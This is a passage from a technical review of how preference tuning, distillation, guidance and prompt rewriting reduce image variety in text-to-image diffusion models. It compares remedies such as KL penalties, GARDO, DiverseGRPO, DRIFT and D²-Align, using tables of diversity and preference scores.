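Guidance is harder to separate from preference tuning. Stein and colleagues found that strong guidance makes images within a category more alike, so a product with a high default guidance setting could look uniform even if its developers had never tuned it on preferences. But tuning can build some of the effect of guidance into the weights. Lee and colleagues ran the whole reinforcement learning stage for Krea 2 without guidance, and the model's unguided images became much closer to guided ones early in training.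 Turning guidance off in a tuned product would therefore not restore the look of an unguided base model.

Fast generators are usually made by distillation, which trains a student model to match a slower teacher in a few steps. Some methods, such as DMD2, approximately minimize KL(student ‖ teacher). This divergence is an average over the student's own images, so it only lightly penalizes the student for omitting kinds of images the teacher makes. If the teacher produces one look 10% of the time and the student drops it but keeps the others in proportion, the divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. The reverse divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), would be infinite.

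In *Posterior Matching Distillation*, Yesiltepe, Berner and colleagues (2026) compared the variety of images from several four-step students. They generated eight images for each of 1,632 prompts, so the Vendi score, which measures variety, can be at most 8. They measured HPSv3 separately, on COCO captions. PMD is their own method, and RTDMD adds a reward for human preference during distillation.

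| Generator and version | Vendi score | DreamSim diversity | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, undistilled | Not reported | Not reported | 8.23 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2.48 | 0.218 | 8.99 |
| SDXL, DMD2 | 2.52 | 0.241 | 10.35 |
| SDXL, LCM-LoRA | 3.12 | 0.310 | 6.58 |
| SDXL, PMD | 4.46 | 0.460 | 10.02 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, undistilled | Not reported | Not reported | 11.67 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, four-step release | 2.32 | 0.196 | 12.41 |
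| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, RTDMD | 1.85 | 0.117 | 15.59 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, PMD | 3.37 | 0.350 | 12.58 |

The SDXL students were all distilled from the same generator, but the most varied has 1.8 times the Vendi score of the least varied. The distillation method therefore evidently has a large effect on variety. The comparison leaves out the undistilled teachers, so it is unknown how much variety distillation removes overall.

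Distillation can also raise preference scores. DMD2 increased SDXL's HPSv3 score by about two points without the preference reward that RTDMD adds. A fast model with high scores and repetitive images can therefore look preference-tuned when distillation caused both.

The FLUX.2 results suggest that preference rewards reduce variety further. RTDMD scored more than three points higher on HPSv3 than Black Forest Labs' four-step release, but its DreamSim diversity was 40% lower. The developers may also have distilled the two models differently, so the reward may not account for the whole gap.

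### Rewritten prompts

Some products rewrite a user's prompt before the generator receives it. If a rewriter always turns "a doctor" into a description with soft window light and a blurred hospital corridor, the images will share those features even if the generator could make many others. A rewriter that invents different details each time could make the images more varied.

While building Krea 2's prompt rewriter, Lee and colleagues trained a language model with reinforcement learning, partly on scores for the images that its rewritten prompts produced. They found that such a model can learn "a single safe, high-reward house style". They added a reward for variety among the images, but when they reduced its weight too far, the images quickly became less varied, though they don't report by how much.

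This makes the cause of a product's look harder to identify, because the prompt rewriter is a language model and its preference tuning narrows the images. A product could acquire a house style from preference scores even if its developers never used those scores to tune the image generator.

Someone who studies a finished product sees the combined effect of its data, tuning, guidance, distillation and prompt rewriting. Unusually, Krea has released two versions of Krea 2. It describes Raw as a starting point for further training and doesn't recommend it for making images directly, but recommends Turbo for fast, high-quality results. Comparing them would show how much the look changed, but would mix the effect of making the model faster with that of any other training that separates them. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers would need versions from immediately before and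 after that stage, run with the same prompts, seeds and guidance and with the prompt rewriter switched off.

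## Training remedies that keep the model close to its starting point

The base model already makes varied images, so limiting how far tuning can move the generator can protect variety. The standard way to do this is with a KL penalty. In published tests, the penalty has preserved between a few percent and nearly all of the variety that tuning would otherwise have removed, though it can make the score rise more slowly. Newer methods apply the limit more selectively, or train toward a target distribution instead of the highest possible score.

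### Computing the penalty

Ideally, the penalty would measure how far the tuned model's distribution of finished images has moved from the base model's. No formula gives that divergence directly for a diffusion model, so training compares the two models one denoising step at a time. Both models receive the same noisy image and prompt, and each predicts the next, slightly cleaner image. If the sampler adds random noise with variance σ² at that step, the KL divergence for the step is

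‖μ_tuned − μ_base‖² / (2σ²)

where μ_tuned and μ_base are the two predictions. The sum over all steps is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images. It can be too high, because two models may reach the same images by different routes and the sum charges for those differences too.

Jena and colleagues use a simpler version, which they subtract from the score:

λ Σₜ ‖ε_tuned(xₜ) − ε_base(xₜ)‖²

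Here ε is each model's estimate of the noise in the image xₜ, and λ, which is the same at every step, sets the strength of the penalty. The first formula has the weakness at early steps that *DiverseGRPO* describes. A difference of 0.1 between predictions adds a penalty of 0.5 when σ is 0.1, but only 0.02 at an early step where σ is 0.5.

### How much variety a penalty preserves

Liu, Li and colleagues included GRPO with a KL penalty in their tests of DRIFT. Each table cell gives DreamSim diversity, then the normalized training score.

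| Generator and scorer | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.748 / 0.265 | 0.380 / 0.593 | 0.415 / 0.550 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.748 / 0.302 | 0.425 / 0.541 | 0.434 / 0.596 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.647 / 0.173 | 0.376 / 0.735 | 0.401 / 0.741 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.647 / 0.232 | 0.387 / 0.772 | 0.403 / 0.791 |

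In the first row, the penalty recovered about a tenth of the lost diversity and lowered the score. In the other three rows it recovered 3–9% and the score went up, which is another sign that the plain GRPO runs scored lower than they could have. The table therefore can't show how much the penalty itself lowers the score.

A penalty worked far better for He, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *GARDO*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to pass the object test GenEval and measured diversity as the average distance between images' DINOv3 features. Without a penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and diversity fell from 21.8 to 15.9. With a penalty on every image, diversity stayed at 21.7 but the score reached only 0.81.

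The difference between the two papers may come partly from the strength of the penalty, and the type of reward probably matters too. A photograph and a drawing can both pass GenEval, so a generator can improve while keeping its mix of styles. PickScore rates the style itself, so it rewards style changes that the penalty discourages.

These results also show why variety should be compared at equal scores. An untuned generator has lost no variety, so any method can seem to protect variety simply by tuning less. For a fair test, researchers can save several checkpoints, or vary the strength of the restraint, and plot variety against score for each method. The third row of the table is close to a fair test because its two scores happen to be almost equal, and there the penalty's advantage in diversity is 0.025.

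### Restraining early and late steps differently

Plotting such a curve for a KL penalty takes a lot of compute, because each strength needs its own training run. In Jena and colleagues' experiments, one run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. They tried eight strengths, so each pairing of generator and scorer took 256 GPU-hours. The best strength also differed between generators, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down in training at strengths that suited SDXL.

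They also object that the penalty restrains all steps alike, so it resists the desired change of finish in the late steps as well as the loss of compositions in the early ones. The argument is sound, but their experiments don't test it well, because they passed the gradients of both the penalty and the score through only the last sampling step. The penalty therefore affected the early steps only through the shared weights.

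Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, tried tuning from the later steps only, using a small generator of celebrity faces that takes no prompt. First they checked which steps DDPO had changed by starting an image with the tuned model and finishing it with the base model. Most of the difference came from the early steps. Even when they switched to the base model halfway, the result was close to a fully tuned image.

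HRF takes a generated face, adds noise to return it to an intermediate step, and has the model finish it several times. DDPO then reinforces the completions that score well. The face's broad structure is already present at the intermediate step, so training has less chance to favor one structure over the others. HRF uses fixed ranges of starting steps, while a variant, HRF-D, searches for the starting step that raises the score most without moving the images far from the originals.

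| Training | LAION score | Vendi score (CLIP features) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.11 | 10.34 |
| DDPO on all steps | 5.55 | 4.55 |
| HRF | 5.18 | 9.89 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 9.59 |

HRF's score rose only 16% as much as DDPO's, although Barceló and colleagues describe the scores as similar. A straight line from the base model to DDPO gives a rough estimate of the diversity to expect at each score. At HRF's score, the line gives a Vendi score of 9.4, so HRF's 9.89 is barely an improvement. At HRF-D's score, it gives 6.4, well below HRF-D's 9.59. HRF-D's advantage is probably real, though it would shrink if DDPO lost most of its variety near the end of training.

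HRF-D did even better when the reward was the size of the image's JPEG file. It produced larger files than DDPO (38.8 against 21.6) and had a higher Vendi score (10.3 against 8.6). File size has little to do with taste, but the comparison doesn't depend on any correction because HRF-D scored higher on both measures.

Training only the late steps doesn't guarantee variety, since the method that produced the uniform astronauts passed the gradient through only the last step. Late steps also can't do much to fix a wrong number of objects or a bad layout.

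*DiverseGRPO* keeps training the early steps but gives them a stronger KL penalty. It beat GRPO with an ordinary penalty on both diversity (0.450 against 0.415) and score (0.653 against 0.550) in Liu, Li and colleagues' test with PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also rewards variety directly, so the stronger early penalty may account for only part of the gain.

### Penalizing only doubtful scores

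GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images whose scores look least trustworthy, about 10% of them. It ranks each image within its batch by the training score and by two other scorers, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. The image's doubt value is its training-score rank minus the average of its other two ranks. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on the training score, but only 30% on LAION and 40% on ImageReward, has a doubt value of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The images with the highest doubt values get the penalty.

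On GenEval, training with this selective penalty reached a score of 0.95 and a diversity of 20.0. It matched the score of training without a penalty and kept about two-thirds of the diversity that such training lost. The selective penalty helped less in a test of rendering written words, where accuracy was 0.91 and diversity 19.9, compared with 0.92 and 19.4 with no penalty, and 0.86 and 21.3 with a penalty on every image.

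He and colleagues designed the gate to catch false high scores, and they acknowledge that it doesn't directly promote variety. This is a serious limit in preference tuning because if all three scorers rate glossy, centered portraits highly, those images get no penalty and can dominate the output. The penalty instead falls on an odd-looking image that only the training scorer rates highly.

GARDO also replaces the comparison model from time to time with a copy of the current tuned model. These resets keep the penalty from stalling progress, but they weaken the tie to the base model. If resets were used alone, with a penalty on every image and each stage trained to its optimum, the first stage would give probabilities proportional to p₀ · exp(r/β). The second would start from there and give p₀ · exp(2r/β). Ten stages at β = 0.1 would have the same effect as a single stage at β = 0.01. In the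 earlier example with three looks, the mix would be nearly even after one stage and 99% glossy illustrations after ten.

### Aiming for a distribution

Instead of maximizing the score and restraining the result, a developer can specify how often each image should appear and train toward that. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, aim for probabilities proportional to

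p₀(x) · exp(B · r(x))

which is the same optimum as with a KL penalty, with B = 1/β. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are a framework for training models to produce outcomes in such proportions. The new method, ∇-GFlowNet, works with two gradients at each denoising step. One shows how a small change in the image would alter the ratio between the tuned and base models' probabilities. The other estimates how the change would alter the final score. Training reduces the squared difference between them, so it stops pushing once they match, whereas DRaFT pushes for as long as the score can rise.

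Liu, Xiao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION predictor for 200 updates. DRaFT reached a score of 10.16 with a DreamSim diversity of 0.042, while ∇-GFlowNet reached 7.90 with 0.297. The base model scored 5.83 with 0.359. It is hard to tell from these figures which method is better, because their scores differ by more than two points. A more useful comparison is with DAG-DB, an older GFlowNet method designed for high scores without reference to the base model. It reached 7.73, close to ∇-GFlowNet's score, but its diversity was only 0.159. They also plotted checkpoints from every five updates, and ∇-GFlowNet had the better trade-off between score and diversity there too.

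Much of the remaining variety may come from stopping after 200 updates rather than from the target distribution. For the LAION score, the researchers tested values of B from 5,000 to 10,000. At 5,000, a gap of 0.002 points multiplies the odds between two images by about 22,000, so a model that matched this target would probably favor very few compositions.

Liu, Li and colleagues found little difference between ∇-GFlowNet and GRPO with a KL penalty. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, ∇-GFlowNet had a diversity of 0.419 and a score of 0.557, against 0.415 and 0.550 for GRPO. With HPSv2, it kept slightly more diversity at the same score. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it did slightly worse than GRPO on both measures with either scorer. The two methods have the same optimum, so they should give similar results, but the developers of a competing method ran these tests.

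*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that alternates between searching for good images and learning from them. During the search, the generator proposes several versions of the next denoising step, and the method favors those with higher predicted scores. The generator then trains to reproduce the denoising paths that the search found. This training minimizes KL(search ‖ generator), which heavily penalizes the generator for giving low probability to paths that the search favors. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no comparable pressure to keep rare images.

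On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method, DAV, reached a LAION score of 8.04 with an LPIPS diversity of 0.53. DRaFT had 7.22 and 0.46, and DDPO had 6.83 and 0.48, both measured at the last checkpoint before over-optimization. DAV scored higher than either on both measures, which is stronger evidence than higher diversity at a lower score would be. Adding a KL penalty to DAV lowered its LAION score to 6.99 and raised its diversity to 0.58, still below the base model's 0.65. But the LPIPS measure pools images of different animals, so it could hide some repetition within each prompt.

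The search also takes a lot of computation. Each new search starts from the current generator, so without the added penalty, the score's effect compounds from round to round, as it does with GARDO's resets.

### Scoring unfinished images

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, combine a scorer's gradient with a KL penalty at every step. A soft Q-function estimates the eventual score of an unfinished image, allowing for future penalties. Their method, SQDF, approximates it by predicting the finished image in one jump and scoring that. It then follows the gradient of

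γᵗ⁻¹ · (predicted score) − α · (KL divergence for the step)

where t counts the steps left and γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.9, the score would have full weight at the last step but only 0.6% of that weight with 50 steps left. The KL term keeps its full weight throughout, so the formula restrains early steps far more than late ones.

Kang, Lee and colleagues justify SQDF's discount by saying that early steps have little influence on the finished image. That conflicts with the evidence from Barceló and colleagues and from *DiverseGRPO*. The discount may instead work because early steps decide the composition and SQDF leaves them mostly unchanged. Without the discount, the final score was higher but diversity dropped considerably.

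Their comparisons are among the fairest in this literature. They varied the penalty's strength for SQDF and for versions of DDPO and DRaFT with KL penalties, then compared the full curves. SQDF had the best trade-off at most points. They also tested SQDF with a limited number of queries to the LAION predictor, so they had to learn a substitute scorer during training. In that test, SQDF scored 7.87 with a DreamSim diversity of 0.53. SEIKO, which also uses a KL penalty but sends the gradient back through the sampling steps, scored 7.80 with a diversity of 0.24. Two methods with the same kind of penalty and nearly the same score can therefore differ greatly in variety.

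Tests of SQDF's separate parts are harder to interpret. The full method uses a consistency model, a network trained to make the one-jump prediction more accurate. Removing it raised DreamSim diversity from 0.58 to 0.62 but lowered the score from 7.87 to 7.10. Both changes could simply result from less tuning.

### Early stopping

DDPO and AlignProp both rely on early stopping, which ends training before the images become uniform and needs no penalty. One training run also yields checkpoints at many levels of tuning, whereas each strength of KL penalty needs a new run. In the simple model of training from *DiverseGRPO*, stopping early and adding a penalty give the same result.

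Zhang and colleagues object that early stopping requires someone to keep inspecting the images, which is impractical at scale. A developer could automate the decision, but other preference scorers are unreliable for this, since PickScore and ImageReward scores barely reflected the damage in Chen and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run. Measuring DreamSim diversity at each checkpoint and stopping when it falls to a chosen limit would be more direct.

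The checkpoint plots for ∇-GFlowNet effectively test early stopping, because every earlier DRaFT checkpoint is an early-stopped model. ∇-GFlowNet kept more variety than DRaFT at the same score. Early stopping limits the loss of variety, but a method that loses variety quickly will have little left by the time it reaches a useful score.

### Keeping the base model's faults

The main objection to all these methods is that the base model isn't ideal. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that tying a generator to it limits what the generator can learn. In theory, a KL penalty rules out only content that the base model never produces, though rarer content needs a larger score advantage to become common. If the base model produces a look once in 1,000 images, raising it to half of all images requires a score advantage of about 6.9β over the alternatives. For a look that appears once in a million images,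 the figure is only 13.8β.

In practice, training can fall well short of that optimum. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects, then asked it for ten or eleven, which the base model got right 1% of the time.

| Training (2,000 steps) | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
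| GRPO, no penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The stronger penalty clearly held back the new ability. The weaker one lowered accuracy on the trained numbers but made almost no difference for ten or eleven. GARDO did best, though the version in this test also rewards variety, so its selective penalty may not explain the whole improvement. All the runs were the same length, and longer training might have narrowed the gaps.

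The objection is stronger when the base model itself lacks variety. If a generator draws White doctors in 95 of 100 images and the scorer rates images equally regardless of the doctor's race, a KL penalty keeps that proportion. Some researchers also treat the base model as the ideal in their evaluations. Barceló and colleagues, for example, count the Vendi score closest to the base model's as the best.

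## Training remedies that reward variety or correct the scorer

Some remedies change the reward, either by adding a reward for variety or by trying to remove the scorer's bias toward one look. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't change the scorer, so training still favors whichever look scores highest.

### An early attempt with LPIPS

In 2023, after dropout had failed to stop DRaFT from collapsing on the LAION predictor, Clark and colleagues tried adding a reward for differences between images in the same training batch. To save computation, they compared the first image only with the last, the second only with the second to last, and so on. They measured the differences with LPIPS and with Euclidean distance, and found neither satisfactory. A large weight on LPIPS made the images in a batch differ more, but it lowered their aesthetic scores and could make them look overly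 stylized.

A generator can exploit a diversity reward just as it can exploit a preference score. In DisCo, which rewards distinct faces, the generator avoided repeated faces by leaving people out.

The design of the LPIPS term made this more likely. For experiments of this size, Clark and colleagues used batches of four images, which gives two pairs, and their prompts were the 45 animal names. If the prompts in a batch are random, two paired images show the same animal only about one time in 45. The term therefore mostly rewarded the generator for making a cat look different from a horse, which does little to make cats look different from each other. LPIPS also responds strongly to texture and color, so exaggerating the style is an easy way to raise it.

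### Extra reward for rare groups

*DiverseGRPO* compares only images made for the same prompt. It first measures the DreamSim distance d between every two images and converts it to a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Spectral clustering, a method that divides a network into tightly linked parts, then sorts the images into groups. Each image gets a bonus that depends on the size of its group:

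E = √(N/n)

where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the number in the group. If 16 images form groups of 12, 3 and 1, the bonuses are 1.15, 2.31 and 4. Training adds the bonus, times a weight, to the preference score and then computes GRPO's advantages as usual.

The effect is easiest to see in the paper's equation for how the shares of different looks change during training. In the earlier example, snapshots scored 0.70, studio portraits 0.75 and glossy illustrations 0.80, and training without a penalty ended with only illustrations. Suppose the clustering puts each look in its own group, and the bonus has a weight of 0.1. A look with share w then gets a bonus of 0.1/√w, which grows as the look gets rarer. Training settles where the score plus bonus is the same for all three looks, at about 18% snapshots, 29% portraits and 53% illustrations. This mix doesn't depend on the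 base model's proportions, as it would with a KL penalty.

The bonus does not help a look that has disappeared entirely, because an image must appear in a sample to earn it. The clustering also divides the images into a set number of groups, so if they are nearly identical, the bonus rewards trivial differences. A badly distorted image could form a group of its own and earn the largest bonus, so the preference score has to be strong enough to outweigh that bonus.

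The other part of *DiverseGRPO* constrains the early denoising steps, where the usual KL penalty is weak. It applies the penalty without dividing by the noise variance in the first four steps and removes it from the rest. The penalty therefore covered 40% of the ten steps used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two-thirds of the six used for FLUX.1-dev.

The full method raised DreamSim diversity by 14–19% compared with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, diversity rose from 0.128 to 0.152 with PickScore and from 0.163 to 0.185 with HPSv3. On FLUX.1-dev with PickScore, it rose from 0.138 to 0.158. The final PickScore was also slightly higher in all three cases.

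Part of the gain comes from adding a restraint to a baseline that had none. In a test of the separate parts, the early restraint alone increased variety, and adding the bonus increased it further. The paper also shows a rare composition, a side view of an elephant, that appeared at training step 720. With the bonus, the generator still produced varied images late in training.

### DRIFT's three changes to training

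DRIFT, the method from Liu, Li and colleagues, changes which images the generator learns from, adds noise to the prompts, and rewards differences between images.

For each prompt, the generator makes twice as many images as training will use. DRIFT measures the DreamSim distances between them and keeps only the tightest cluster containing half of them. Liu, Li and colleagues explain that discarding the most unusual images helps protect variety because scores within these clusters tend to be less spread out, and large differences in score drive collapse.

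That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a narrower spread of scores doesn't alone make the updates smaller. The selection may help by removing individual images with extreme scores, which would otherwise dominate an update. It also prevents training from making the unusual images it discards less likely, though training can't reinforce them either.

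Selection improved both diversity and PickScore in a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where both versions generated 16 images per prompt. Training on all 16 gave a DreamSim diversity of 0.468 and a normalized PickScore of 0.536, while training on the selected eight gave 0.582 and 0.730.

The second change applies to the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the generator. During training, DRIFT replaces the embedding e with

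√w · e + 0.05 · √(1 − w) · n

where n is random noise and w rises from 0 at the first denoising step to 1 for the last 40% of the process. The result is then rescaled to the original embedding's mean and spread. At the first step, noise replaces the prompt completely, but by the time w reaches 0.5 the noise has only a twentieth of the prompt's weight. The disturbance therefore mostly affects the steps that set the composition. Adding noise during training increased variety even when the final prompts had none, whereas adding it only at test time made no noticeable difference.

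The third change is a diversity reward. For each image, it is the average squared distance between that image's DreamSim representation and those of the others in its group:

dᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) · Σⱼ ‖E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)‖²

where E(x) is the representation of image x, and the sum covers the other G − 1 images. DRIFT caps this reward so that a few strange or broken images can't dominate. It then computes separate GRPO advantages for the preference score and the diversity reward, and adds them with a weight of 0.5 or 0.6 on diversity. Computing them separately keeps a change in the scale of one reward from drowning out the other.

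Among checkpoints with similar scores, the diversity reward alone raised DreamSim diversity by 50%, compared with 24% for the selection and 9% for the prompt noise. All three together raised it by 84%.

### How much variety DRIFT preserves

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, DRIFT reached a DreamSim diversity of 0.570, compared with 0.380 for plain GRPO and 0.748 for the base model. It therefore avoided about half of GRPO's diversity loss. But DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, so it should do best on this measure.

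The table repeats the calculation for three measures, using (method − GRPO) / (base model − GRPO). A result of 100% means no loss compared with the base model, and 0% means no improvement on GRPO. The *DiverseGRPO* paper does not compare its method with a base model, but Liu, Li and colleagues also ran the method and provide that comparison.

| Generator and scorer | Method | DreamSim | CLIP | Vendi score | Training score |
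|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | *DiverseGRPO* | 19% | 9% | 11% | 0.653 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | DRIFT | 52% | 20% | 19% | 0.919 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | *DiverseGRPO* | 20% | 10% | 21% | 0.646 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | DRIFT | 46% | 21% | 13% | 0.925 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | *DiverseGRPO* | 23% | 14% | 17% | 0.859 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | DRIFT | 34% | 23% | 21% | 0.913 |
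| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | *DiverseGRPO* | 8% | 9% | −6% | 0.825 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | DRIFT | 23% | 24% | 13% | 0.900 |

DRIFT's advantage is clearly smaller on measures it didn't train on. It avoided up to 52% of the diversity loss as measured by DreamSim, which it trained on, but 13–24% as measured by CLIP and the Vendi score. In a larger test with 100 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, the three figures were 63%, 43% and 25%, so the gap narrowed but didn't disappear. CLIP is not a fully independent check, because DreamSim is partly built from it.

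The form of the reward may explain some of the gap, because a generator that alternates between two very different compositions can have as high an average distance between outputs as one that produces many compositions.

DRIFT still scored higher than *DiverseGRPO* in all four settings and produced more variety in all but one comparison, the Vendi score with HPSv2 on the older generator. GARDO, which also rewards variety, had roughly the same DreamSim diversity and scores as *DiverseGRPO*. However, DRIFT's developers ran all the methods, and their plain GRPO runs probably scored lower than they should have, so other teams may find smaller differences.

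### Does the diversity reward change the goal?

Liu, Li and colleagues claim that the diversity reward doesn't change which generator is optimal for the original score. They rely on potential-based shaping, a reinforcement learning technique that gives each state a value, called its potential, and rewards each step for the change in potential. In DRIFT, the potential is the image's diversity d, so the reward for a denoising step from state s to state s′ is γd(s′) − d(s), where γ is a discount factor.

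Over a whole denoising path, the intermediate terms cancel. With T steps, the total is

γᵀ d(finished image) − d(initial noise)

Liu, Li and colleagues set the second term to zero, which leaves a reward for the diversity of the finished image. That reward can change the optimum. Suppose one image has a preference score of 0.80 and a diversity of 0.2, while another has 0.75 and 0.5. With γ = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on diversity, their totals are 0.90 and 1.00, so the image with the lower preference score ranks higher.

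The proof mishandles the last step. It subtracts each state's weighted diversity from the best total reward still available from that state. Once the image is finished, no further reward is available, so the remaining value must be zero with or without shaping. That requires a potential of zero for every finished image. Any other constant would also be harmless, since it would add the same amount to every path. But DRIFT's potential differs between finished images, and without that difference no diversity reward would be left.

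The proof also treats diversity as a property of a single state, but an image's diversity depends on the other images in its group. The same image can therefore earn a different reward if the generator changes.

This doesn't make DRIFT less useful in practice, because if the reward left the optimum unchanged, the ideal generator would still make only the top-scoring image, and DRIFT could at best delay the collapse. Liu, Li and colleagues say they aim to reduce collapse during training and don't guarantee that it disappears. But developers who use DRIFT should expect a trade-off between variety and preference, set by the weight on diversity. In the paper's tests, too large a weight slowed the rise in PickScore.

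### Correcting the scorer

Chen and colleagues change the scorer instead. HPSv2.1 gave a high score to an oily, overworked image even though the prompt asked for minimalism, but the score fell when they added "realistic" to the prompt. Choosing such words by hand is slow, so their method, D²-Align, learns a similar change to the scorer's representation of the prompt.

HPSv2.1 turns the image and the prompt into embeddings, and the score is their cosine similarity. D²-Align learns one vector b, which it uses for every prompt. From the prompt's embedding e, it makes two altered versions, each rescaled to length 1:

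e₊ = (e + b) / ‖e + b‖

e₋ = (e − b) / ‖e − b‖

It then combines them as

ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋)

and scores the image against ẽ instead of e. Chen and colleagues use ω = 1.5. Ignoring the rescaling, ẽ is then e + 2b, so the correction simply moves every prompt in the same direction.

The first stage trains b for 3,000 steps with the generator frozen. The second stage freezes b and tunes the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

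The first stage adjusts b to raise the corrected scores of the frozen generator's images. In the observation about "realistic", by contrast, the change to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. Nothing in the training of b refers to gloss, variety or human judgment. The correction could still work if the base model's images are less glossy than the ones HPSv2.1 would otherwise encourage, because b would then shift the scores toward the plainer look. In that case, D²-Align would partly be another way of staying close to the base model.

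The results are very good on DivGenBench, which measures how much range a generator shows when prompts ask for it. The last row comes from a separate experiment that added the learned vector to DanceGRPO without changing its other settings.

| Tuning of FLUX.1-dev | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variance | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
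| D²-Align, HPSv2.1 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| D²-Align, HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 | 0.314 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1, with correction | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.319 |

D²-Align did better than the base model on all four kinds of variety with either reward, though only slightly on tone. A tuned model can show more range than its base by following prompts more closely, because most of the benchmark tests whether the generator produces the different styles, faces and tones that prompts name. With HPSv2.1 alone as the reward, D²-Align's CLIP score, which measures prompt-following, rose from 0.315 to 0.323, but its GenEval score fell from 0.663 to 0.636.

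Human evaluators also preferred D²-Align's images. Twenty people compared images from five models for 100 prompts and chose D²-Align's overall 48.2% of the time, whereas five equally good models would each be chosen about 20% of the time. In a separate study of variety, D²-Align won 37.3% of the votes on style and 33.7% on tone, compared with 18.2% and 26.7% for the base model.

Different amounts of tuning complicate the comparison. D²-Align tuned the generator for 20 steps and gained 0.033 on HPSv2.1, while DanceGRPO ran for 300 steps and gained 0.051. In the last row of the table, the correction also helps in DanceGRPO's own setup, but the gain on HPSv2.1 shrinks to 0.009. Some of that drop is intended, since the correction is meant to stop rewarding part of what HPSv2.1 scores highly. Still, these results don't show that a generator can keep its variety while reaching DanceGRPO's original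 score.

The corrected scorer still rates each image separately, so the argument by Jena and colleagues applies to it too. Enough tuning without a penalty should therefore still end in collapse.

### Combining scorers

Adding a second scorer is simpler than correcting the first. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding CLIP as a second scorer reduced most of DanceGRPO's and Flow-GRPO's diversity losses.

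Combining scorers in a weighted sum can slow collapse by shrinking the score gaps between looks, but it can't prevent collapse in principle, because the sum is itself a scorer with a highest-scoring image. Suppose one scorer rates the glossy version of an image 0.05 higher than the plain version, and a second rates the plain one 0.04 higher. Their sum favors gloss by only 0.01. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.01, the first scorer alone would multiply the odds of gloss by e⁵, or about 148, but the sum would multiply them by only 2.7. If both scorers favored gloss, adding them would widen the gap instead. A second scorer is therefore most useful when it favors different looks from the first, but many preference scorers favor similar ones.

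The weights are hard to set because scorers use different scales. Clark and colleagues combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. They then scaled down the weights learned in tuning to reduce overfitting, so their sample images don't show the effect of the combined scorers alone. Multi-GRPO, described in the GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues, avoids the scale problem by computing a separate advantage for each scorer and then adding the advantages. DRIFT does much the same with preference and diversity.

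Clark and colleagues also combined two scorers after training. They tuned one set of LoRA weights on PickScore and another on HPSv2, then added the two sets in different proportions. The images changed smoothly from one style to the other as the proportions changed. A developer could use this to offer several looks without training a new model for each, but the images for one prompt wouldn't necessarily be more varied at any given proportion.

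### Requirements and costs

| Remedy | What it needs | Added work | Did training use the main measure of variety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiverseGRPO* | Several images per prompt and DreamSim | Distances and clustering for each prompt | Yes, DreamSim |
| DRIFT | Several images per prompt and DreamSim | Twice as many images; selection adds 28% to training time | Yes, DreamSim |
| D²-Align | A scorer that compares image and prompt embeddings | 3,000 steps to learn the correction | No |
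| Combined scorers | At least two scorers, and a weight for each | Another score for every image | No, in Chen and colleagues' tests |

The 28% for DRIFT was measured on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and would probably differ for a larger generator. Nearly all the extra time went into generating the additional images and computing their DreamSim representations. Calculating the distances and choosing the images took about a hundredth of a second per training round.

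D²-Align's 3,000 preparatory steps adjust only one vector, and developers can reuse it, as the DanceGRPO experiment shows. But the method doesn't directly apply to the LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, or to HPSv3, which processes image and text together in a vision-language model. DRIFT and *DiverseGRPO* work with any scorer, including a program that counts objects, because they only add to its score.

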